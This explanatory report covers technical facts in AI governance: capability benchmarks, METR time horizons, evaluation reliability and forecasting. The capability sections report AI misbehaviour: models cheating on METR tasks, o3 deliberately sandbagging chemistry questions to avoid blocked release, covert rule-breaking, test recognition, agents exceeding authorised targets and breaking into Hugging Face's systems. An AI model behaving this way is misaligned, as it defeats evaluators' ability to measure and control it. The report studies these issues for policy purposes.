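# Technical facts in AI governance: capabilities, social impacts and threat models

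## What are the technical parameters of AI governance, and when do they matter?

AI governance means the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The term can also express the aspiration that these arrangements should lead to good decisions. Dafoe's *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, gives both senses and includes behaviour and norms from every part of society as well as the acts of governments.

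Many decisions in AI governance depend on technical facts about what a system can do, how soon a later one will do more, how its spread changes work or politics, and how someone could use it to cause a disaster. A technical parameter is a technical fact that affects which governance measures are necessary or workable. Whether a chatbot can help an untrained person produce a dangerous virus is a technical parameter, because the answer affects who should have access to the chatbot. The number of layers in its neural network is also a technical fact, but it rarely affects what a regulator should do.

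### Two maps of the field

The idea that technical questions form a distinct part of AI governance goes back at least to a 2018 research agenda by Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) divides the research into the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance, and compares the whole task to building a new city. Studying the technical landscape is like learning the price and strength of steel. AI politics is like the competing aims of developers, residents and businesses, who may harm one another in pursuing them. Ideal governance is like working on the master plan for the city that everyone would agree to build if they could.

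Dafoe treated the technical landscape as the foundation for the other two because technical facts can determine which policy planning is worth doing. For example, some researchers expect AI to improve suddenly across a broad range of tasks. Dafoe observed that if they are right, much of the work on predicting which capabilities will arrive first is wasted, since most of them will arrive together.

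*Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, gives a more detailed classification. It uses the term "strategic parameters" for features of the world that "significantly determine the strategic nature of the advanced AI governance challenge". Technical parameters concern the technology, its risks and the difficulty of making it safe. Deployment parameters concern who is likely to develop advanced systems and how they will use them. Governance parameters concern how, when and why an intervention could succeed. Maas adds that people who disagree about what to do often do so because they disagree about one of these parameters.

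Maas divides the technical parameters into four parts. Capabilities fall under the technical landscape, which covers the forms advanced AI might take, the paths and timelines by which developers might reach it, and whether any warning would precede a jump in capabilities. A second part covers general social impacts, with models of how AI might affect economic growth, inequality, science, democracy and international stability. A third covers threat models for extreme risks, which describe who or what causes a specific harm, through which steps, and where AI makes a difference. The fourth is the alignment problem, the difficulty of building systems whose goals match their developers' intentions.

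The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of convenience. Dafoe counts computing power, talent and data as part of the technical landscape, while Maas lists trends in computing power and data under deployment because they help to determine who can build an advanced system. Maas estimated that his review captured at best about 70% of the relevant work. It dates from November 2023, so its entries are more out of date than its categories.

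### Some basic terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, explains how developers make these systems. A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of connected processing units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes on its examples. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Inference is the calculation the finished model does each time somebody uses it, for instance to plan a trip. Recent "reasoning" systems do more of this calculation, working through intermediate steps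 before they answer.

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas a machine's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they use about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total.

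A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so an unchanged model can lose that status when more capable ones appear. Developers of many frontier models keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the models over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, not what it tends to do. The score depends partly on elicitation (testers' efforts to bring out the model's best performance) and on the harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions). A model can therefore score low because it lacks the capability or because the test failed to bring it out.

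### Where a fact enters a decision

Technical facts affect whom a rule covers, what it requires, when it must apply, and whether anyone can enforce it.

Lawmakers need a measurable feature to identify the systems they are worried about. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", using a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's terminology, classes this as "governance misspecification", where a law targets a proxy for the real concern and the proxy matches that concern less and less over time. The EU AI Act runs a similar risk because it uses training compute to help identify the most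 capable models.

Facts about capability can also determine what developers must do, or choose to do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies therefore released them with additional safeguards, although failing to rule out a danger is much weaker than having evidence that it exists. A regulator who required such evidence would have concluded from the same tests that the additional safeguards were not needed.

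When a rule needs to apply depends on whether anyone can undo a release. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add a filter later. Nobody can recall open weights, and users can remove their safeguards more easily. A duty to test an open-weight model for dangerous capabilities therefore has to apply before release, because if a test finds them afterward, the developer can do little about copies other people hold.

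Otherwise sensible rules may fail because they are technically hard to enforce. For example, a law could require developers to put watermarks (hidden identifying marks) in AI-generated images. Skilled people can remove these marks, according to findings by Bengio and colleagues reported in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard (*AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*). Such a law would still help with careless or honest users, but it would do little to stop a determined fraudster.

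*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* gives a similar list of uses for technical analysis in policy: identifying where intervention is needed, assessing which measures would work, and designing mechanisms for enforcement, incentives or compliance. It does not list timing separately, though it arguably should, since a measure that works on an unreleased model may be useless a week later, once the model has been released.

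### When is a fact worth knowing?

A fact about AI matters for governance if learning it could change a decision. Many true and interesting facts don't meet this test. In 2018, Dafoe similarly advised researchers that a question is more likely to be important if the answer would directly inform an urgent policy decision.

In a hypothetical case, a government can require a safeguard that costs $10 million. The safeguard prevents a loss of $100 million if a certain danger is real and has no benefit if it is not. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected loss without the safeguard is p × $100 million, while the cost with it is always $10 million. The two are equal at p = 10%, the break-even probability. On average, the government does better with the safeguard when p is above 10% and without it when p is below 10%.

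Suppose now that somebody could establish for certain, before the decision, whether the danger is real. The government would buy the safeguard only when it needed it, at an expected cost of 10p. The most it should pay for this perfect information is what it saves:

value of information = min(100p, 10) − 10p

| Probability that the danger is real | Best choice without information | Expected cost without information | Expected cost with perfect information | Value of the information |
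|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no safeguard | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5% | no safeguard | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | either | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | safeguard | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | safeguard | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Information is most valuable at the break-even point, where buying the safeguard and going without it have equal expected costs. It is worth less when the probability of disaster is 50%, even though uncertainty about the danger is greatest there, because the government would buy the safeguard anyway and could save only the 10 it costs. At 90%, the government has little need for further study.

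Real tests are imperfect, and their errors can make them worth much less than perfect information, or even nothing. If p = 5% and a test detects a real danger 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 20% of the time, a positive result raises the probability to about 17%. That is enough to justify the safeguard, and the test is worth 1.7, compared with 4.5 for perfect information. If the test detects the danger only 60% of the time and gives false alarms 40% of the time, a positive result raises the probability to about 7%. This is still below the 10% needed to justify the safeguard, so the test is worth nothing for this decision: although it gives some information about the danger, the government would do the same whatever the result.

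The calculations also assume that a government can absorb the loss and average it out over many attempts. But some of the harms at issue would happen only once and be irreversible, and a person may reasonably refuse to treat a 5% chance of such a loss, valued at 100, as equivalent to losing 5 for certain.

People may also disagree about whether the loss is 100. The break-even probability is the cost of the safeguard divided by the loss it prevents, so someone who puts the loss at 1,000 will act at a probability of 1%, while someone who puts it at 20 will wait for 50%. They may agree that p is 5% and still want opposite policies, and no capability evaluation can settle that disagreement. *Components of strategic clarity*, an essay about people who work on long-term AI governance, reports that they were unsure about both the technical landscape and which policy goals to pursue.

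### Acting early or waiting for evidence

In the example, the government learns first and chooses afterwards, but with a new technology this is often impossible. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course easily, but they know too little about its effects to know what to change. By the time they do, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Lawmakers who define "advanced AI" early face the same problem, because they must choose a category before anyone understands the technology's limits, and a poor category can be hard to repeal.

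Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious damage. A regulator who acts late in Collingridge's dilemma at least knows what has gone wrong, whereas in the evidence dilemma the regulator may never catch up, because AI systems have been superseded by the time studies of them appear. In July 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI likewise said in its *Preliminary Report* that once the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

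In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. By September, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, held that three ingredients researchers had long warned about had come together outside the laboratory, the Hindustan Times reported in *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. These were an AI system with the wrong goal, enough skill to pursue it, and surroundings that leave it free to do so. Part of the change comes from different definitions. The February assessment concerned systems outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", while the panel's definition requires only that people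 cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Even so, an authoritative summary needed serious qualification within eight months.

Advocates of precaution can point to history as well as to the speed of AI development. Maas cites a review of nearly 100 environmental disputes in which somebody had invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that incomplete proof is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. The reviewers found that false alarms were rare, and that fear of them had often stalled action despite enough evidence of possible harm. Maas also records that an effort in the mid-2000s to put "killer robots" on the humanitarian disarmament agenda failed because people thought the subject too speculative. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argues that without common rules, each further advance in AI leaves governments and the public with less influence over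 where it leads. He told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). It is uncertain how far the environmental record applies to AI, because some of the dangers are forecasts about systems that nobody has built.

Some historical cases also support waiting to regulate. Maas lists weather modification, deep seabed mining, self-driving cars and virtual reality as technologies that drew legal attention long before they matured, possibly with counterproductive results. Early rules may target the wrong thing, as the export controls on computers did, and they can delay benefits in medicine or science. Maas collects cases of regulating too early and too late but doesn't count how often each mistake occurs, so the cases provide no base rate for choosing between acting early and waiting.

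Some opposition to early rules has little to do with evidence. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. His objection is about who would hold power, and it is hard to think of a test result that would resolve it. At the same meeting, more than 20 countries signed an open letter asking UN members to explore creating an international institution to govern AI.

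Whether to regulate before the evidence is clear depends largely on which mistakes people can correct. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty that turns out to be pointless, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. The case for precaution is therefore strongest when the measure is cheap and easy to revise and the harm is permanent. The case for waiting is strongest when a rule would be costly and hard to remove and people can repair the damage done without it. An "if-then" commitment is an attempt to avoid choosing between the two. A developer or regulator decides in advance which safeguard will follow if a test shows that a model has reached a stated capability. This defers the cost of the safeguard until there is evidence for it, but it works only if the test detects the capability in time. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release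 became harder during 2025, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. Developers and regulators can therefore keep getting results from a test long after those results have become too unreliable to act on.

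## What can AI systems do now, and how well is that known?

The best AI systems of late 2026 can write and repair software, prove theorems and operate a computer with little help. They are weaker at work that nobody can check quickly, such as deciding what to research next. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Changing the scoring rule or the harness, the software that runs the model on the tasks, can change a score enough to affect a regulator's decision.

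### Strong on checkable work, weaker on judgement

AI systems have become faster and more accurate at operating computers. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

The most dramatic claims are in mathematics. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Machine checking makes a hidden gap in the argument unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal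 statement matches the Riemann hypothesis. A report from one commentator is also weak evidence for such a major result.

Results on everyday research work are more mixed. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools) could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's caution that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they now hand over harder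 ones, the figures understate the progress.

The best AI systems still fall short on tasks that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evaluations by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

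Training explains some of this unevenness. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It works best on tasks where software can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. Benchmarks may exaggerate the models' overall strength, because their designers also prefer tasks that a computer can score. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this preference skews benchmarks towards tidy problems and away from messy real work, even within computer science.

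Public tests also miss the most capable models. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for three unreleased models that were better than any available to the public. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before. That conclusion rests on well-specified tests, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, and outsiders cannot check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

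### Saturated tests and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer distinguish between them or measure further improvement. *Think Fast* is a suite of benchmarks that tests what models can do without writing out their reasoning. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks from the suite, while the earlier GPT-5.5 had saturated four. The curve that researchers use to estimate ability from these scores no longer fits well because there are so few failures left.

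Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that newer and harder tests can take over from saturated ones. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch looks for the values that best reproduce the scores it has collected, using the formula

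expected score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a far more capable one should score close to 100%. Because some models have scores on both old and new benchmarks, Epoch can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

Epoch put GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 on this scale and GPT-6 Astra at 167. iXBT reports that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. Because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, only differences between scores are meaningful, and these scores don't mean that Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5.

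The index can help a regulator decide which models count as frontier models. It is much less useful for deciding whether a model has a particular dangerous capability, because a model that excels at mathematics and fails at biology can have the same score as one that is fairly good at both.

Combining benchmarks does not fix the faulty ones. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from public software projects, and automated tests decide whether a model's fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so an excellent programmer could have scored well below 100%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel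 out. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. By then, a regulator might have spent years treating failures caused by faulty tests as limits of the models.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Benchmark percentages have no natural unit. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed using the time a task takes a person. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

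METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task under the same instructions as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that attempts of one hour and four hours average to two. One task, which appears in a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is to speed up a program by using graphics chips, and it takes a specialist about eight hours. METR then runs each model six times on each task and checks for runs that cheated. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which has the same S-shape as the one behind the ECI:

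P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is 50%. Each doubling of t lowers P by an amount that depends on β.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. For P to be 80%, the expression inside σ must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, which gives

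80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.39/β)

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.4 doublings, so β is about 0.41. With a curve this shallow, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only a third. The chance of success therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer, and raising it from 50% to 80% requires much shorter tasks. The same curve gives these values:

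| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The top row is an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

The relevant row depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to let an agent work unsupervised needs a high success rate, and even the 27-minute horizon may be too long for it. Someone planning a cyberattack can try repeatedly and needs only one attempt to work. Because the curve is symmetric, it puts the 20% horizon at about 52 hours, and ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would give an 89% chance of at least one success.

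Real attempts at the same task are not independent, however. In METR's analysis, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would not help an attacker with the kind of task the model always fails, but the model can already do some tasks near its horizon reliably.

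Progress can also look different at the 50% and 80% success rates. *METR Benchmarking*, from the third-party site Metavert, gives values taken from METR's data in October 2026. The best model's 50% horizon roughly doubled, from about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later. The 80% horizon, which measures the longest task a model can do fairly reliably, rose only from 66 to 70 minutes.

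### How measurement choices change the horizon

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes on the larger suite, although the model was the same. The long tasks were the least certain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that should take a person eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. It later warned that this suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. After these changes and a later correction to the curve-fitting, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was still about 4.9 hours, but Metavert gives its 80% horizon as 49 minutes, nearly double the original 27. Newsroom America reports that METR updated its measurements again in November 2026, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer.

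The human times are also uncertain. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate, however, changed by less than 10% in every version. A legal threshold set at a fixed number of hours would therefore rest on less certain evidence than a claim about how quickly horizons are growing.

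Equal ratios on the time-horizon scale do not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. So moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

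A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on a small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks lay in the range that separated the best models of the time, so one or two more successes would lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning problems, which developers were training their models to do anyway. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

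Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google about their own researchers' work to estimate horizons outside a benchmark. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from capability scores were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Some of that gap comes from how human time is defined. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. The projected horizons would still be three or four times longer after adjusting for that. An error in the projection would also widen the gap, even if METR's measurements were sound. Still, anyone who reads a horizon as the length of job an AI can take over from an employee will probably overestimate that length.

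Cheating has had an even larger effect. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited flaws in a task or its scoring in many runs instead of doing the work. Its 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if these runs count as failures, 71 hours under an intermediate treatment, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for models with a horizon of 40 hours or more. A regulator who used the lowest figure would not apply them. A regulator who used 71 hours would, and one who used 270 would probably conclude that they should have applied to earlier models too. Counting cheating as failure understates a model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, but counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. It is best to report the range and treat the cheating as a separate finding,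 since a model that finds ways around a scoring system may also find ways around other controls.

### The same model in a different harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which a model must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness it uses for every developer, and the model scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long task.

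A regulator who saw only the 62.7% figure would conclude that people are still clearly better at learning in an unfamiliar setting. The 99.9% figure suggests that the gap has closed and that the benchmark is saturated. The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing developers, and the foundation treats it as the like-for-like result. But 99.9% is the better guide to what customers could do with Astra, provided that they can get the same features.

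No harness is best for every model. When METR moved its original tasks from one evaluation system to another, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR found the fall in o3's scores statistically significant, but the rise for Sonnet could have been chance. A developer that tests a new model with last year's harness may therefore fail to bring out the model's full ability, a problem evaluators call under-elicitation.

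### When a model recognises the test

If a model behaves differently because it is being tested, better testing tools cannot fix the problem. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published experiments on "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Training against this behaviour cut its rate in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers increased this awareness and more when the researchers reduced it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests better, in which case the rate in ordinary use would be higher than 0.4%.

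These figures concern what a model tends to do, but capability tests have a similar weakness because a model may deliberately underperform, or "sandbag". In one of the experiments, o3 read that a high score on chemistry questions would prevent its release, and deliberately answered some of them wrongly. A regulator who saw only the score could not have reliably judged the model's knowledge of chemistry.

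Models' ability to recognise tests also makes good results harder to interpret. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may be better at noticing that a scenario looks like a test. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the score alone.

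### Capability gains from outside the model

Even an honest test that elicits a model's abilities well measures only what the model can do with the tools the testers had. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that a growing share of progress comes from improvements outside the model itself, which they call "non-model gains".

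Some of these gains come from giving a model more computation for each answer, which lets it try more approaches and check its work. The paper cites researchers who got Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to match the larger o3-mini by making it combine and refine many attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 likewise beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

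Systems built around a model can extend its capabilities. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Such a design costs far less than training a new model, and others can freely copy it once someone publishes it. Restricted assets can also extend a model's capabilities. For example, a government might combine a model with classified data on pathogens or undisclosed software flaws, which the developer could not have used in its own tests.

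The paper raises a concern about rules that depend mainly on testing a model before release. If most of the capability comes from training, a developer can measure the danger once and choose its safeguards. If users can add a lot of capability afterwards, the developer has to anticipate every harness and budget they might use. The paper expresses doubt that this is feasible.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what tools and extra computation can achieve. Big Sleep and most other striking examples used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that controlling those models remains the most effective measure. Goemans and colleagues largely accept this, and they want to supplement model testing with duties for system builders, cloud providers and others. They reply that improvements outside the model let weaker models do what only the best could do before, so more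 people can reach a dangerous capability even if frontier models do not improve.

How much this matters depends on the size of the gains, which the paper does not establish. Its examples show that large gains occur, but the authors selected those examples and call for better measurement. Most of the authors work for a company that might want to share its responsibilities with others. The ARC-AGI-3 results, which came three months later, support the paper's case, since changing only the harness raised a frontier model's score by 37 percentage points.

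### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A successful run proves that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test. This sets a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone with more money, better tools or special data might get it to do more. A rule that lets a developer omit safeguards needs an upper bound, meaning good reason to believe that nobody likely to have access could make the model do the dangerous task.

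Failed runs are only weak evidence of an upper limit on what a model can do. If a model fails a task six times out of six, its true success rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. After 300 failures in a row, that limit falls to about 1%. The limit applies only to the same model with the same harness and budget, so more failures would not show how the model would perform with a better harness.

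Regulators can get closer to an upper bound on what a model can do by narrowing the question. Goemans and colleagues describe a shift from asking what a model can do at most to asking what someone with given resources could get from it in a given time. Testers could then work for three months with the budget of, say, a small criminal group. The result would not cover a state with classified data, so a rule that relied on it would need to specify whom it was meant to stop.

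Developers can also use a safety margin. If a score of 80% on some test would mark a serious danger, and a better harness could plausibly add 30 points, the safeguards should start at 50%. They will then sometimes apply to harmless models, which is acceptable when the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the harm. Developers have to guess how much future tools will add, so they also need to repeat their tests as new techniques appear. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for such techniques. The margin for an open-weight model has to be right at release, because nobody can recall the model afterwards.

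## How far ahead can AI progress be predicted?

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a fairly steady pace since late 2024, so forecasters can make a reasonable guess at the best model's score six months ahead. But forecasts of when AI will match skilled people at most work differ by decades. A law can take years to pass and come into force, so lawmakers often need long-range forecasts, which are the least reliable.

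Forecasters project AI capabilities in four main ways. Trend extrapolation extends a past trend and doesn't require a theory of what causes it, so it can't be used to predict when that cause will stop operating. Models of inputs and feedback calculate progress from what drives it, such as chips, researchers and AI's own help with research. They can represent a change of pace, but the modeller has to guess quantities that nobody has measured well. Surveys and forecasting sites collect people's judgements, which can draw on any kind of evidence, though it is often unclear how people weighed it. Scenarios describe several possible futures, usually without saying how likely each one is.

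Interest rates also provide some evidence of when investors expect advanced AI. People who expected AI to make them rich soon, or to kill them, would have less reason to save, and interest rates would rise. Maas's 2023 review lists the argument that real interest rates show investors don't expect advanced AI soon, provided that markets use information efficiently.

### When might AI complete a month of work?

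METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours of skilled human work. A working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings between the two is

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

The date then depends on how long each doubling takes. The long-run figure is 196 days, and METR (2026) got the same result when it combined its enlarged set of tasks with older estimates for the earliest models. For models released since 2024, the figure is only 89 days. Others, including Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, estimate about four months; the Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) calculated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days, 17 if every 89 days, and 8 if every four months.

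The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out. The same calculation from each end of that interval gives these dates for a 167-hour horizon:

| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | May 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
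| 4 months | October 2027 | May 2027 | July 2026 |
| 196 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |

This arithmetic is not a forecast, because it attaches no probability to any date and gives no reason for the pace to continue. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an April 2026 study that found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Developers train those models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. This training used little computing power at first, so it could grow quickly. Once it takes up a large share of the total computing power for training, it can't keep growing faster than the total, and progress may slow, though AI's help with research could speed it up.

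Newer measurements don't settle which rate is right. Starting from 12 hours, the three rates imply horizons of about 33, 60 and 109 hours by mid-November 2026, all beyond the 16 hours at which METR's January suite stops being reliable. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in METR's March evaluation. That is well inside the interval for Opus 4.6, so the two results alone can't establish growth. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in June was either below Opus 4.6's or longer than a working month, depending on how METR counted cheating.

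A forecast of when AI will do a month of work fairly reliably should start from the 80% horizon, which was 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. A month is 7.2 doublings away, which would take until November 2027 at the fastest rate and December 2029 at the slowest. But Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours, which is 1.8 doublings closer. The increase may have been a real jump or mostly noise. Either way, a date that one new model can move by months is too unstable to plan around.

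### What forecasters expect, and what they mean

Surveys produce very different dates partly because their questions differ. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median chance of 80% that most panellists will agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens before 2100, the median date is 2050, or 2047 among superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments). The panel's forecasts therefore imply a chance of roughly 40% (80% × 50%), not 50%, that it happens by 2050.

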